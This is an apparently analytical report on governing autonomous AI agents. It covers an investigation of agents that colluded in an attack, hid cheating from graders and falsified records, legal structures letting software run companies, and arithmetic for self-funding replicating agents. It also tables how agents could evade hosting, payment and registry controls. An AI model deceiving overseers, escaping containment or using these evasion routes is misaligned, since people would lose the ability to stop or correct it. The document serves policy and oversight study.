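The investigators had good access to what the agents did. They read about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning, and when they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where noted.

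The independent investigators had much less access to information about what people at OpenAI did. OpenAI set the period they would examine, from June 26 to July 13, which left out the May sighting and the July 19 alert. The effectiveness of the safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training and OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope. The findings are therefore strong on how the agents cooperated but include little about who approved what. The account of the decisions on June 27 and July 7 relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements.

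The records have weaknesses. Many agents aimed to hide their cheating from the grader, and in at least 96 of the records they falsified some of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but they could have missed more skillful ones. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case it played down an agent's deception. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

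Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge a conflict that any invited investigator would face. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as air crash investigators, by law if companies wouldn't agree.

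METR has made the milder request that companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR with broader terms than OpenAI's. It was initially to run for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, and it is uncertain how much it will be able to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, leaves out most of the evidence that METR had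 found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the ground that it could help competitors.

Evidence from people with no connection to the companies is rare. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, describes volunteers who look for traces of AI agents on the open web. One of them correctly identified the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded, apparently within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, but he already knew from Anthropic that there was a package to look for. Anthropic started searching only because OpenAI had gone public, and OpenAI made the connection after Hugging Face had. A company may therefore have reported no incidents because it ran safer experiments or because it did not look for any.

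## Agents with no human in charge: what the law allows and what has been observed

Once OpenAI's staff realised what was happening in July 2026, they could shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, because the models were running on OpenAI's computers. Nobody would have that control over an agent that had no owner and paid for its own computer.

An agent could end up with no human in charge because somebody releases it on purpose, because it escapes from a test, or because it loses its owner, as in the earlier example of the shopkeeper who dies. Requiring a licence for experiments would help with escapes, since the licensing authority could demand better containment. It would stop a deliberate release only if the person responsible was willing to obey the law. It would not apply to the shopkeeper's agent, which was never part of an experiment.

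An experiment can also be risky without making ownerless agents more likely. A laboratory might run a highly autonomous agent for a month on a machine that switches off at the end, whatever the agent does. The agent could do a lot of damage in that month, so the trial may deserve a strict review, but the agent will stop running when the trial ends. A modest shopkeeping agent that can renew its own server rental is less dangerous from day to day but more likely to end up with nobody in charge. Preventing ownerless agents therefore means controlling what any agent needs to keep running: a computer, money, a model and, for some kinds of business, a legal identity.

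### A company run by software

Unlike software, a company can own a house or sign a contract in its own name. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested that software could act through a company with no owners. He chose the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose owners are called "members". A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how an LLC makes decisions.

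Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps for putting a program in control of a company. First, a founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member. Second, the founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to follow a particular program's decisions. Third, the founder gives the company the hardware the program runs on and any rights in the code. Finally, the founder leaves the company, which then has no members. The program now decides what the company buys and which contracts it enters.

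The program could be simple. Bayern suggests one that brokers cloud storage, with a lawyer on retainer so that the company doesn't lose a lawsuit by failing to reply. The company would still have to obey the law, and the state could sue or dissolve it. But nobody inside the company would have the authority to overrule the program.

Lawyers mainly dispute the last step. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this rule is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. New York's default is 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

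A founder can also avoid the rule about memberless companies by setting up two companies. The founder gives each an operating agreement that defers to the software, makes each company a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has one member, so the rule does not apply.

Another of Bayern's methods keeps human members but makes them powerless. A founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no every time. At most 980 members could then vote for a change, so none would pass. A regulator who checked only that the company had human members would find nothing wrong.

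### Whether courts would accept it

Matthew Scherer is the main critic of the four-step method. According to Bayern, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) relies heavily on how the statutes define an LLC. New York's law, for example, defines one as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Scherer also thinks that legislators expected people to run these companies, and that courts would reject the alternative as absurd.

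Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes when a company may continue without members. Virginia lets an LLC begin with no members and sets no default time limit. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years. Bayern argues that software could run the company during that time.

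These replies show that the statutes allow memberless companies, but not that legislators meant to allow permanent ones. Bayern acknowledges that some provisions exist for "shelf" companies, which lawyers register in advance and keep until a client needs one. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), by UCLA law professor LoPucki, also questions Bayern's reading of the New York law and the uniform act. But LoPucki accepts that the two-company version works, so Scherer's objection to memberless companies, even if it were right, would not rule out companies with no human in charge.

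Bayern also argues, more practically, that a court would have no good reason to intervene. In a made-up case, a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. If they sue, it is unclear what they have lost or what the court should do. Returning the house to the seller, who has already received the full price, would give the seller a windfall.

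The argument is convincing for a harmless homeowner but much less so for a company that has defrauded its customers, because in the second case a court would have victims to protect. Bayern accepts that the law should deal with such abuse directly. But dissolving the company would not switch off the software, which might have copies elsewhere and money the court could not reach.

A founder might need only one state that permits a company with no human in charge. American courts generally use the law of the state where a company is registered to govern its internal affairs, so the company could operate in other states too. Bayern, Burri and colleagues have examined similar arrangements under German, Swiss and British law.

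### LoPucki's case that such companies are inevitable

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation. A person may have written the algorithm, but must no longer be able to modify it. A company would therefore not count if its founder kept the password needed to change the algorithm, even if the founder rarely used it.

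LoPucki considers entities with no human in charge inevitable because they have three advantages over businesses that people control. They can act faster, they don't lose knowledge when staff leave, and nobody can meaningfully hold them responsible. LoPucki expects them to do best in crime, where being impossible to punish helps most.

But a founder who lets software run a company and keeps the right to step in also gets the first two advantages. Giving up control has mainly one extra benefit, which is that it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible, and that would appeal most to people who plan to break the law. LoPucki does mention more respectable motives, such as a donor's distrust of a charity to follow instructions after the donor's death. A few people may plausibly create companies that no human controls, but the three advantages don't show that such companies will be common.

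LoPucki argues that the law would have to change in four ways to prevent or control algorithmic entities. Governments would have to regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them. They would also have to prohibit algorithms from controlling legal entities and require every entity to reveal its beneficial owners, meaning the people who really own or control it. The fourth change would be to trace international payments automatically and in real time.

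LoPucki thinks competition between jurisdictions makes such reforms nearly impossible. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else, while the law of the first place still governs it. Governments earn money from registrations, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. If a state banned algorithmic control, founders who wanted it would register elsewhere, and the state would lose revenue.

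The same competition weakens checks on who is behind a company. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 incorporation firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any identity document. In an earlier test, one of the researchers got a Nevada corporation and an account at a large American bank using only a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

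### What has changed since 2018

The history of ownership disclosure only partly supports LoPucki. LoPucki cited an estimate that an earlier version of the federal disclosure bill had a 1% chance of passing, but Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and companies began reporting their owners in January 2024. Competition between states did not stop the federal government from overriding them all.

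The US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners in an interim rule in March 2025. On August 11, 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that deals with financial crime, announced that it was making the exemption permanent and would delete the information Americans had already filed. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* describes this as "not necessarily" the end of reporting by American companies. The Corporate Transparency Act remains law, so a later administration could presumably restore the requirement.

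The loss of these filings matters, but it is easy to exaggerate. A truthful filing would have given investigators a person to question, though not necessarily one who could still stop the software. A founder who planned to disappear could have filed a false name, and LoPucki had complained that the 2017 version of the bill didn't require anyone to verify the information.

Several states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person", according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites the appointment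 of AI-powered robots as chief executives among the reasons for the bill.

Other bills are less advanced. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it appears not to have become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law about AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules. In Kentucky, a legislator has proposed that nobody should be able to use AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

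Laws that only redefine "person" largely fail to block Bayern's method, because the software doesn't need to be a person. The company is the legal person, and its operating agreement commits it to follow the software. The Ohio General Assembly's proposed *H. B. No. 469* comes closer to the ban on algorithmic control that LoPucki wanted. It would also forbid organisations from appointing an AI system to a management role and prevent AI from owning property, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). A founder might still argue that the software holds no management role and the company is only following its operating agreement, or register the company in another state.

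A more effective law would require every company to have a named person with the power to overrule its software, and apply to companies from other states that do business locally. Ohio's bill takes a position on whether AI is conscious, which such a law would not need to do. The Regulatory Review mainly criticizes these laws for settling that question with no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new science.

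Some states have moved in the opposite direction, changing their business laws to accommodate companies operated entirely through computer code (Reyes, 2021, *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*). Vermont allows an LLC to arrange its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology, a shared record kept by many computers. Wyoming allows an LLC to register as a decentralised organisation. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how a law clinic explored whether an AI could be the managing member of such an LLC. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* recommends a compromise that would allow AI managers in private firms that are not corporations but keep human managers in corporations, whose failures can do more damage.

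### How an agent could keep itself running

A company with nobody in charge poses little danger if its software stops when it can't pay for its servers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent would need to keep running on its own. It would have to carry out tasks without real-time human oversight, obtain and spend enough money to sustain itself, move or copy itself so that no single party could easily shut it down, and adapt to changes in its surroundings. The paper calls an agent with all four properties "self-sovereign". Such an agent need not choose its own purpose, and the paper assumes that it keeps whatever goal its developer gave it.

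They arrange the path to this point in four levels, which measure independence from a sponsor rather than from a user.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with tools, while a sponsor pays | End the process or revoke its passwords |
| 2 | Earn enough to pay its own costs | Close its server or account, even if it has money left |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other computers | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
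| 4 | Also rewrite its tools, strategies and code | Do the same while keeping up with its changes |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue covers its operating costs over some period, such as a week. Those costs come from running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work. At level 3, the agent's line of copies survives if new copies start faster than people take old ones down.

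The two conditions are connected because an agent has to pay for its copies. In a hypothetical example, each copy earns $30 a day and costs $24 a day to run, leaving $6 a day. If setting up a new copy costs $30, each copy can pay for a new one every five days.

If people take down a quarter of the copies each day, the average copy lasts four days and starts 0.8 others. The population shrinks by about 5% a day, so 100 copies become about 50 in two weeks, and the population eventually dies out. If people take down a tenth of the copies each day, the average copy lasts ten days and starts two others. The population grows by about 10% a day and doubles in about seven days.

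Early on, whether a line of copies survives depends largely on chance. At the lower takedown rate, a line that begins with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, because people may remove that copy before it has started another. If ten copies are running, the chance that all their lines die out is about one in 1,000. An early response is therefore far more effective than the same effort a month later.

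Reducing the agent's income can also stop the population from growing. If each copy earned $27 a day instead of $30, it would have $3 to spare and could start only 0.1 new copies a day. With 0.1 takedowns per copy per day, the population would stop growing on average. This 10% fall in revenue would halve the rate of copying because the profit margin was already thin. Copies that compete for the same work might cause such a fall themselves.

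The example assumes that people find each copy separately. If every copy depends on one cloud company or model provider, a single decision could remove them all.

A developer can also keep some control through the agent's wallet. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which all the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can cut off their funds. In another, each copy has its own wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer. In the most independent arrangement, each copy keeps its whole surplus. They expect the first two to appear earlier because those arrangements pay the developer. If that is right, most early self-funding agents will have a person who profits from them and whom a court could hold liable.

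### Whether agents can earn a living

Qu and colleagues thought in April 2026 that steady self-funding was still out of reach. They cited the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In the figures they used, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

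If a customer pays only for acceptable work, an agent with a 2.5% success rate needs a project's price to be 40 times the cost of an attempt to break even. At 41.3%, the price needs to be only about 2.4 times the cost. The 2.5% figure is therefore no longer a good reason to think that agents can't support themselves.

The index still doesn't show that they can, because it supplies the projects. An independent agent would have to find customers, win their trust and collect payment. Qu and colleagues also point out that researchers lack good tests that measure revenue and cost together.

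One agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its builder's LinkedIn post. Another system's developer advertises operating costs of about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. If the blogging agent had run continuously at that price, it would have made about $32 before other expenses. It would also have depended on a publishing platform that could close its account at any time.

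Spore.fun is the closest example in these sources to a population of self-funding agents. It began in 2024. Its agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts, sell digital tokens to raise money, and launch successors. They run on secure hardware designed so that not even the person who deployed an agent can extract its keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites a study of Spore.fun in which some agents survived and others died out, agents exploited quirks of the platforms, and descendants behaved differently from one another.

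Spore.fun shows that agents can hold money and produce successors, but it is weaker evidence that they could support themselves by working. Qu and colleagues note that most such systems rely on a single source of income, typically "meme coins", cryptocurrencies that people buy largely for fun or speculation. A policy change by one platform could cut off that income. Such agents have some features of levels 2 and 3, but lack the varied income and adaptability that would make them hard to stop.

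### Agents whose owners have died

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a design fiction, an invented document from the future used to explore a real problem. It describes a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting warn that without such a rule, agents would become "feral" when their owners died, lost their passwords or stopped paying attention.

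An agent of this kind carries on as before until it can't pay its next bill, but nobody is checking whether its behaviour has changed. Hu and Fangting expect such agents to drift towards whatever behaviour keeps them solvent. After an agent stops, anyone can revive it, even years later, by sending it money.

The paper then describes ways to defeat its own standard. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the owner's agents. Stricter checks would make that harder, but they would also make a fake verified identity more valuable. In the last scenario, an agent buys credentials, hires people to pass the identity tests, and names the resulting fake person as its heir, so it has a human owner on record but no real person controls it.

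The story does not show that any of this has happened or how likely it is. It also makes the agents sound harder to stop than they may be. The blockchain can preserve an agent's wallet and instructions, but the model needs physical computers, whose operators can refuse to run it. Blockchain programs can sometimes be stopped too. Hu and Fangting recall that in 2016 Ethereum's users halted one rogue program by changing the rules of the whole network, although the decision was bitterly contested.

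The fiction is most useful for showing how much depends on what happens to an agent when nobody acts. Hu and Fangting have agents pass to an heir because nobody can reliably switch them off on a blockchain. Most agents run on rented servers, where a simpler rule is possible under which an agent stops unless a person renews its permission every few months. An agent might learn to fake the renewal, but one whose owner had died or lost interest would stop without anyone having to find it.

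### Trials that involve strangers

Researchers who test agents on the open internet can affect people who never agreed to take part. In the AI Village, for example, a public project, AI models with their own computers pursue open-ended goals online.

The researchers can't get consent beforehand because they don't know whom the agent will contact. They can have the agent identify itself as an AI in its first message, give the address of a responsible person, and stop if the recipient objects. Disclosing that it is an AI would spoil a study of how people treat an agent they believe to be human, so researchers should have to recruit volunteers for such a study. The harm to each stranger may be small, but an agent that sends 1,000 emails, each taking two minutes to deal with, uses more than 33 hours of other people's time.

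Open-source software projects have begun to set their own rules for AI contributions. Volunteers review the code that outsiders send to these projects, and agents can produce code faster than people can read it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examines 281 projects' and organisations' policies on AI contributions. It finds that 83.3% of the policies permit or encourage AI in writing code and 14.9% forbid it.

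Few project policies on AI contributions explicitly ban fully autonomous agents. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions, and about 26 of them (13.8%) were such bans, or fewer than one for every ten policies. But 67.3% of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as a person who has reviewed and understood the code. An agent working alone can't meet that requirement, so these policies effectively exclude its contributions even if they don't explicitly ban autonomous agents.

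These policies let strangers refuse in advance with little effort, and a reviewer could reasonably require an agent to read and obey them. But Hora and colleagues found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects they searched, and a project without a policy has not consented to anything. Enforcement also tends to come after the agent has taken up a volunteer's time, since the two most common countermeasures are aggressively closing the requests and banning the users who sent them.

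### Controls that don't depend on an application

Qu and colleagues recommend shaping the environment in which agents operate instead of relying only on punishment afterwards. They suggest, for example, watching for unusual patterns in automated computer rentals, adding costs to fully automated transactions, and checking for a human in sensitive settings. These measures affect an agent whether or not anyone applied for permission to run it.

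| Control | What it could do | How an agent might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Verify who rents a server and close suspicious accounts | Use lax providers, hire a person to register, or break into servers |
| Payment | Freeze funds or block their exchange for services | Use currencies that no company can freeze, with sellers who accept them |
| Model access | Cut off an account that the model's provider has identified | Run a model that anyone can download |
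| Company registries | Require a named person who can overrule the software | Register elsewhere, file false details or do without a company |

Hosting controls are useful because every copy of an agent needs a computer. In 2025, *RepliBench* found that models struggled to pass identity checks. These checks are probably a weaker obstacle now, since agents can hire people online to do things for them, and Air and colleagues' agents broke into servers instead of renting them.

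Payment controls can work even if they are incomplete. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet by changing a setting in the underlying system, but Hu and Fangting point out that the companies behind some currencies can freeze funds and that websites can refuse to list an agent's tokens. The invented example above shows why even a small loss of income could stop an agent from spreading.

A model provider has unusual power over an agent that uses its model, because closing the right accounts could stop every copy at once. The provider first has to recognise those accounts, which is harder when the agent buys access through a reseller. Closing accounts can't stop an agent that runs on a downloaded model. It would therefore be most effective against agents that use the best proprietary models, and Remote Labor Index scores suggest that those agents are the most likely to earn a living.

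Company registries are the least effective of the four against an agent that conceals itself, because it can hold cryptocurrency without forming a company. Registries would still make it harder for the agent to own a building, open a bank account or sign a long contract. Qu and colleagues also consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal status so that courts could sue them, fine them and require them to carry insurance. They warn that developers could use this status to avoid liability, and prefer to make an agent's funds seizable while keeping the people who enable or profit from it liable. An agent designed for fraud would be unlikely to register.

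All of these controls would burden people. Identity checks at every hosting company would reduce ordinary customers' privacy, and tests to prove someone is human would inconvenience many people to catch a few agents. Governments could limit the burden by concentrating on automated purchases of large amounts of computing, or on accounts that repeatedly launch new copies of the same software.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents. That is a fair objection to promising to prevent every such agent, but a much weaker objection to trying. To make the line die out in the invented example, people only had to remove copies faster than new ones started, not find every copy. This was easiest while there were few copies.

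## What the oversight of other hazardous research shows

Scientists and governments have dealt before with research that might release something able to copy itself. The closest precedents are genetic engineering in the 1970s, experiments that make germs more dangerous, and early computer viruses.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues proposed inserting DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. DNA joined from different organisms is called recombinant DNA. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) recalls fears of new plagues and irreversible environmental damage.

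At first, no authority had to approve such work. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

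About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause in recombinant DNA work. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

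| Estimated risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem unlikely to be much more harmful than the originals | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Might produce something with a significant potential to cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
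| High | Could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, organisms that tests show cannot spread outside |

The statement called for scientists to defer experiments that were too dangerous for any containment then available. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

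Berg and colleagues expected the biggest reduction in risk to come from using bacteria too fragile to survive in nature, so that any that escaped would probably die out. In their statement, they told researchers to test these weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines for the work it paid for. Local biosafety committees reviewed experiments, and an institution that broke the rules could lose its grants. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, extended the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever paid for it.

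The Asilomar statement had described its risk levels as provisional, and NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. In one safety test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened bacteria and found that the bacteria rarely, if ever, infected mice. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against a race to loosen AI rules, presents Asilomar as proof that risky research can proceed under careful controls without sacrificing progress. It quotes Berg's 2008 judgement that none of the countless experiments since the conference had endangered public health.

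That record is good evidence that strict early rules don't have to seriously impede a science, but weaker evidence that the rules prevented disasters. If containment had been preventing serious accidents, some would probably have happened after NIH relaxed it. More likely, most of the experiments were never very dangerous, though nobody could have known that in 1975.

### Research that makes germs more dangerous

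Researchers sometimes alter dangerous germs to learn how they might evolve. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The work raised fears that such a virus would escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

These experiments usually take place in high-containment laboratories, so the policy debate has mostly been about which ones the government should fund. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful or contagious. NIH ended the pause in December 2017 and added a review before funding such grants (The Verge Today, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017).

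A broader policy published in 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before. NIH then suspended projects that might break the new rules, but the White House missed its deadline for writing those rules, as Reason (2025) reported.

The U.S. government finally published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to change a germ or toxin in any of seven ways, such as making it more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might make such a change must go to an independent review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days.

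Researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, so the policy requires the scientist in charge to halt work immediately if it turns out to meet the definition of banned research, and to notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The government had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until both are in place.

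The suspensions show that a ban can reach well beyond the experiments that prompted it. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of the next pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the new policy could be too loose or too strict in practice.

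The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy exempts essential medical products, but a scientist may not know in advance whether an experiment will lead to one.

The policy also doesn't bind organisations that take no federal money, a large gap that it acknowledges. It only "strongly" encourages them to adopt equivalent oversight, and Congress would have to pass a law to stop them from doing dangerous research.

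### Computer viruses and the Morris worm

Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wanted to show that a program could spread by inserting copies of itself into other programs. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes how he wrote such a program in eight hours in November 1983. The administrators of a shared university computer gave him permission for five trials.

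He hid the virus in a useful new program and advertised it on the computer's bulletin board. As precautions, he triggered each infection by hand, kept the code encrypted, recorded where the virus went and removed it afterwards. In every trial the virus gained full control of the system within an hour, and once in under five minutes. The administrators had agreed to the experiment, but apparently not all the users whose programs the virus infected knew about it.

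After seeing the results, the administrators banned all further security experiments. Administrators of other systems negotiated for months and also refused to allow experiments, although Fred Cohen had offered to let their staff supervise everything. They also refused to provide anonymised activity logs, which posed no risk of infection.

In July 1984 he got two weeks on a different computer reserved for the experiment. In August, other administrators let him measure how users shared programs, without releasing a virus. He found that a few users did most of the sharing, and he suggested simple changes that would slow an infection by several orders of magnitude. The bans had blocked harmless work like this along with the risky trials.

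Fred Cohen argued that such bans stop only legitimate research, because people who want to do damage will ignore them. That is a good objection to a blanket ban, but it leaves out well-meaning researchers who make mistakes.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm in November 1988 to demonstrate weaknesses in internet security. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself. Morris didn't ask for permission, and his worm ran on the live internet with no containment except the limits he had written into it.

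One of those limits failed. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally left it alone if it did. Morris expected administrators to defeat the worm by faking the presence of a copy, so he had it install another one time in seven anyway. But the worm contacted the same computers far more often than he had expected. A computer it contacted 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies.

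Thousands of computers slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. A court later sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine.

If Morris had applied for permission, a reviewer could have required a trial on a few isolated computers, where extra copies of the worm would probably have piled up quickly. The reviewer could also have asked how Morris would stop the worm if the network failed.

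### How well the comparison fits AI

Writers on AI have mostly drawn on Asilomar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as evidence that scientists may accept bans on research when they aren't sure they can contain a new threat. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports an earlier study that found similarities between the Asilomar and AI debates, including that the risks are new and hard to reason about.

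In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) reject Asilomar as a model for AI. They argue that it lets a technology's developers decide which risks count, while the public and regulators can only react. Their criticism concerns who makes the rules, so it doesn't show that graded containment would fail.

They also describe a follow-up meeting in 2000, which many of the original organisers attended. The participants concluded that the 1975 approach no longer suited even genetics, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

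The same problem is more serious in AI. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports Berg's observation that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, whereas most AI scientists work for companies. NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants, but that threat has little effect on a company that pays for its own research. A government would need another source of authority, such as a law that, like the Cambridge rule, applies to everyone who does the work.

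A voluntary pause is also harder to arrange among competing firms. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes an AI slowdown as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists of 1974 also competed, but mainly for discoveries, and a pause of a few months put much less money at risk.

Germs copy themselves too, so the ease of copying software is a less decisive difference than it first appears. But software can cross the world in seconds and sit unused on a disk for years. The nearest AI equivalent of a weakened bacterium is a model that can run only on its developer's computers. This safeguard lasts only while the developer keeps the model's weights secure.

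The biggest difference from other hazardous research is that an agent can look for a way out. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 accidents or escape attempts breaches a barrier. A laboratory with one random accident a week would have about a 0.5% chance of a breach in a year. If 1,200 agents each made 100 different attempts, an average of 12 attempts would succeed, and the first agent to get through could tell the rest how. A barrier that has rarely failed in accidents may therefore offer little protection against agents.

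This also makes it harder to relax the rules as evidence comes in. More capable AI models replace the tested ones within a few months, and a model can behave differently because someone is testing it. Neither was true of the bacteria that NIH's researchers tested in the 1970s.

### Graded containment, review boards and near misses

The principle of matching containment to risk also applies outside biology. An agent that edits copies of documents might need only an ordinary sandbox, while a hacking agent without safety filters might need computers with no physical connection to the internet and a person monitoring it throughout. A cap on how many agents run at once would be similar to Asilomar's ten-litre limit. A test with 20 agents could still have revealed a good deal about OpenAI's models, and would have given the agents far fewer chances to find a flaw and cooperate.

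Regulators could also defer dangerous experiments rather than ban them permanently. For example, they could forbid tests that give hacking agents open internet access until developers can show that better containment works. The Asilomar statement tied its deferrals to the containment "presently available", so researchers could earn permission by making progress on safety.

Review boards are already spreading to AI. China's 2026 rules on AI ethics require institutions to have ethics committees and tiered reviews, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). The Asilomar meeting suggests a reason to include outsiders on such boards. Quartz reports Berg's observation that the scientists there recognised the risks of other people's experiments but not their own.

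A board also needs to hear about near misses, failures that could have caused harm but didn't. NIH's current rules require immediate notice of even a potential exposure in laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, according to its summary of proposed changes (NIH 2026). A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to report in May 2026, when its staff saw agents using the internet without permission, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

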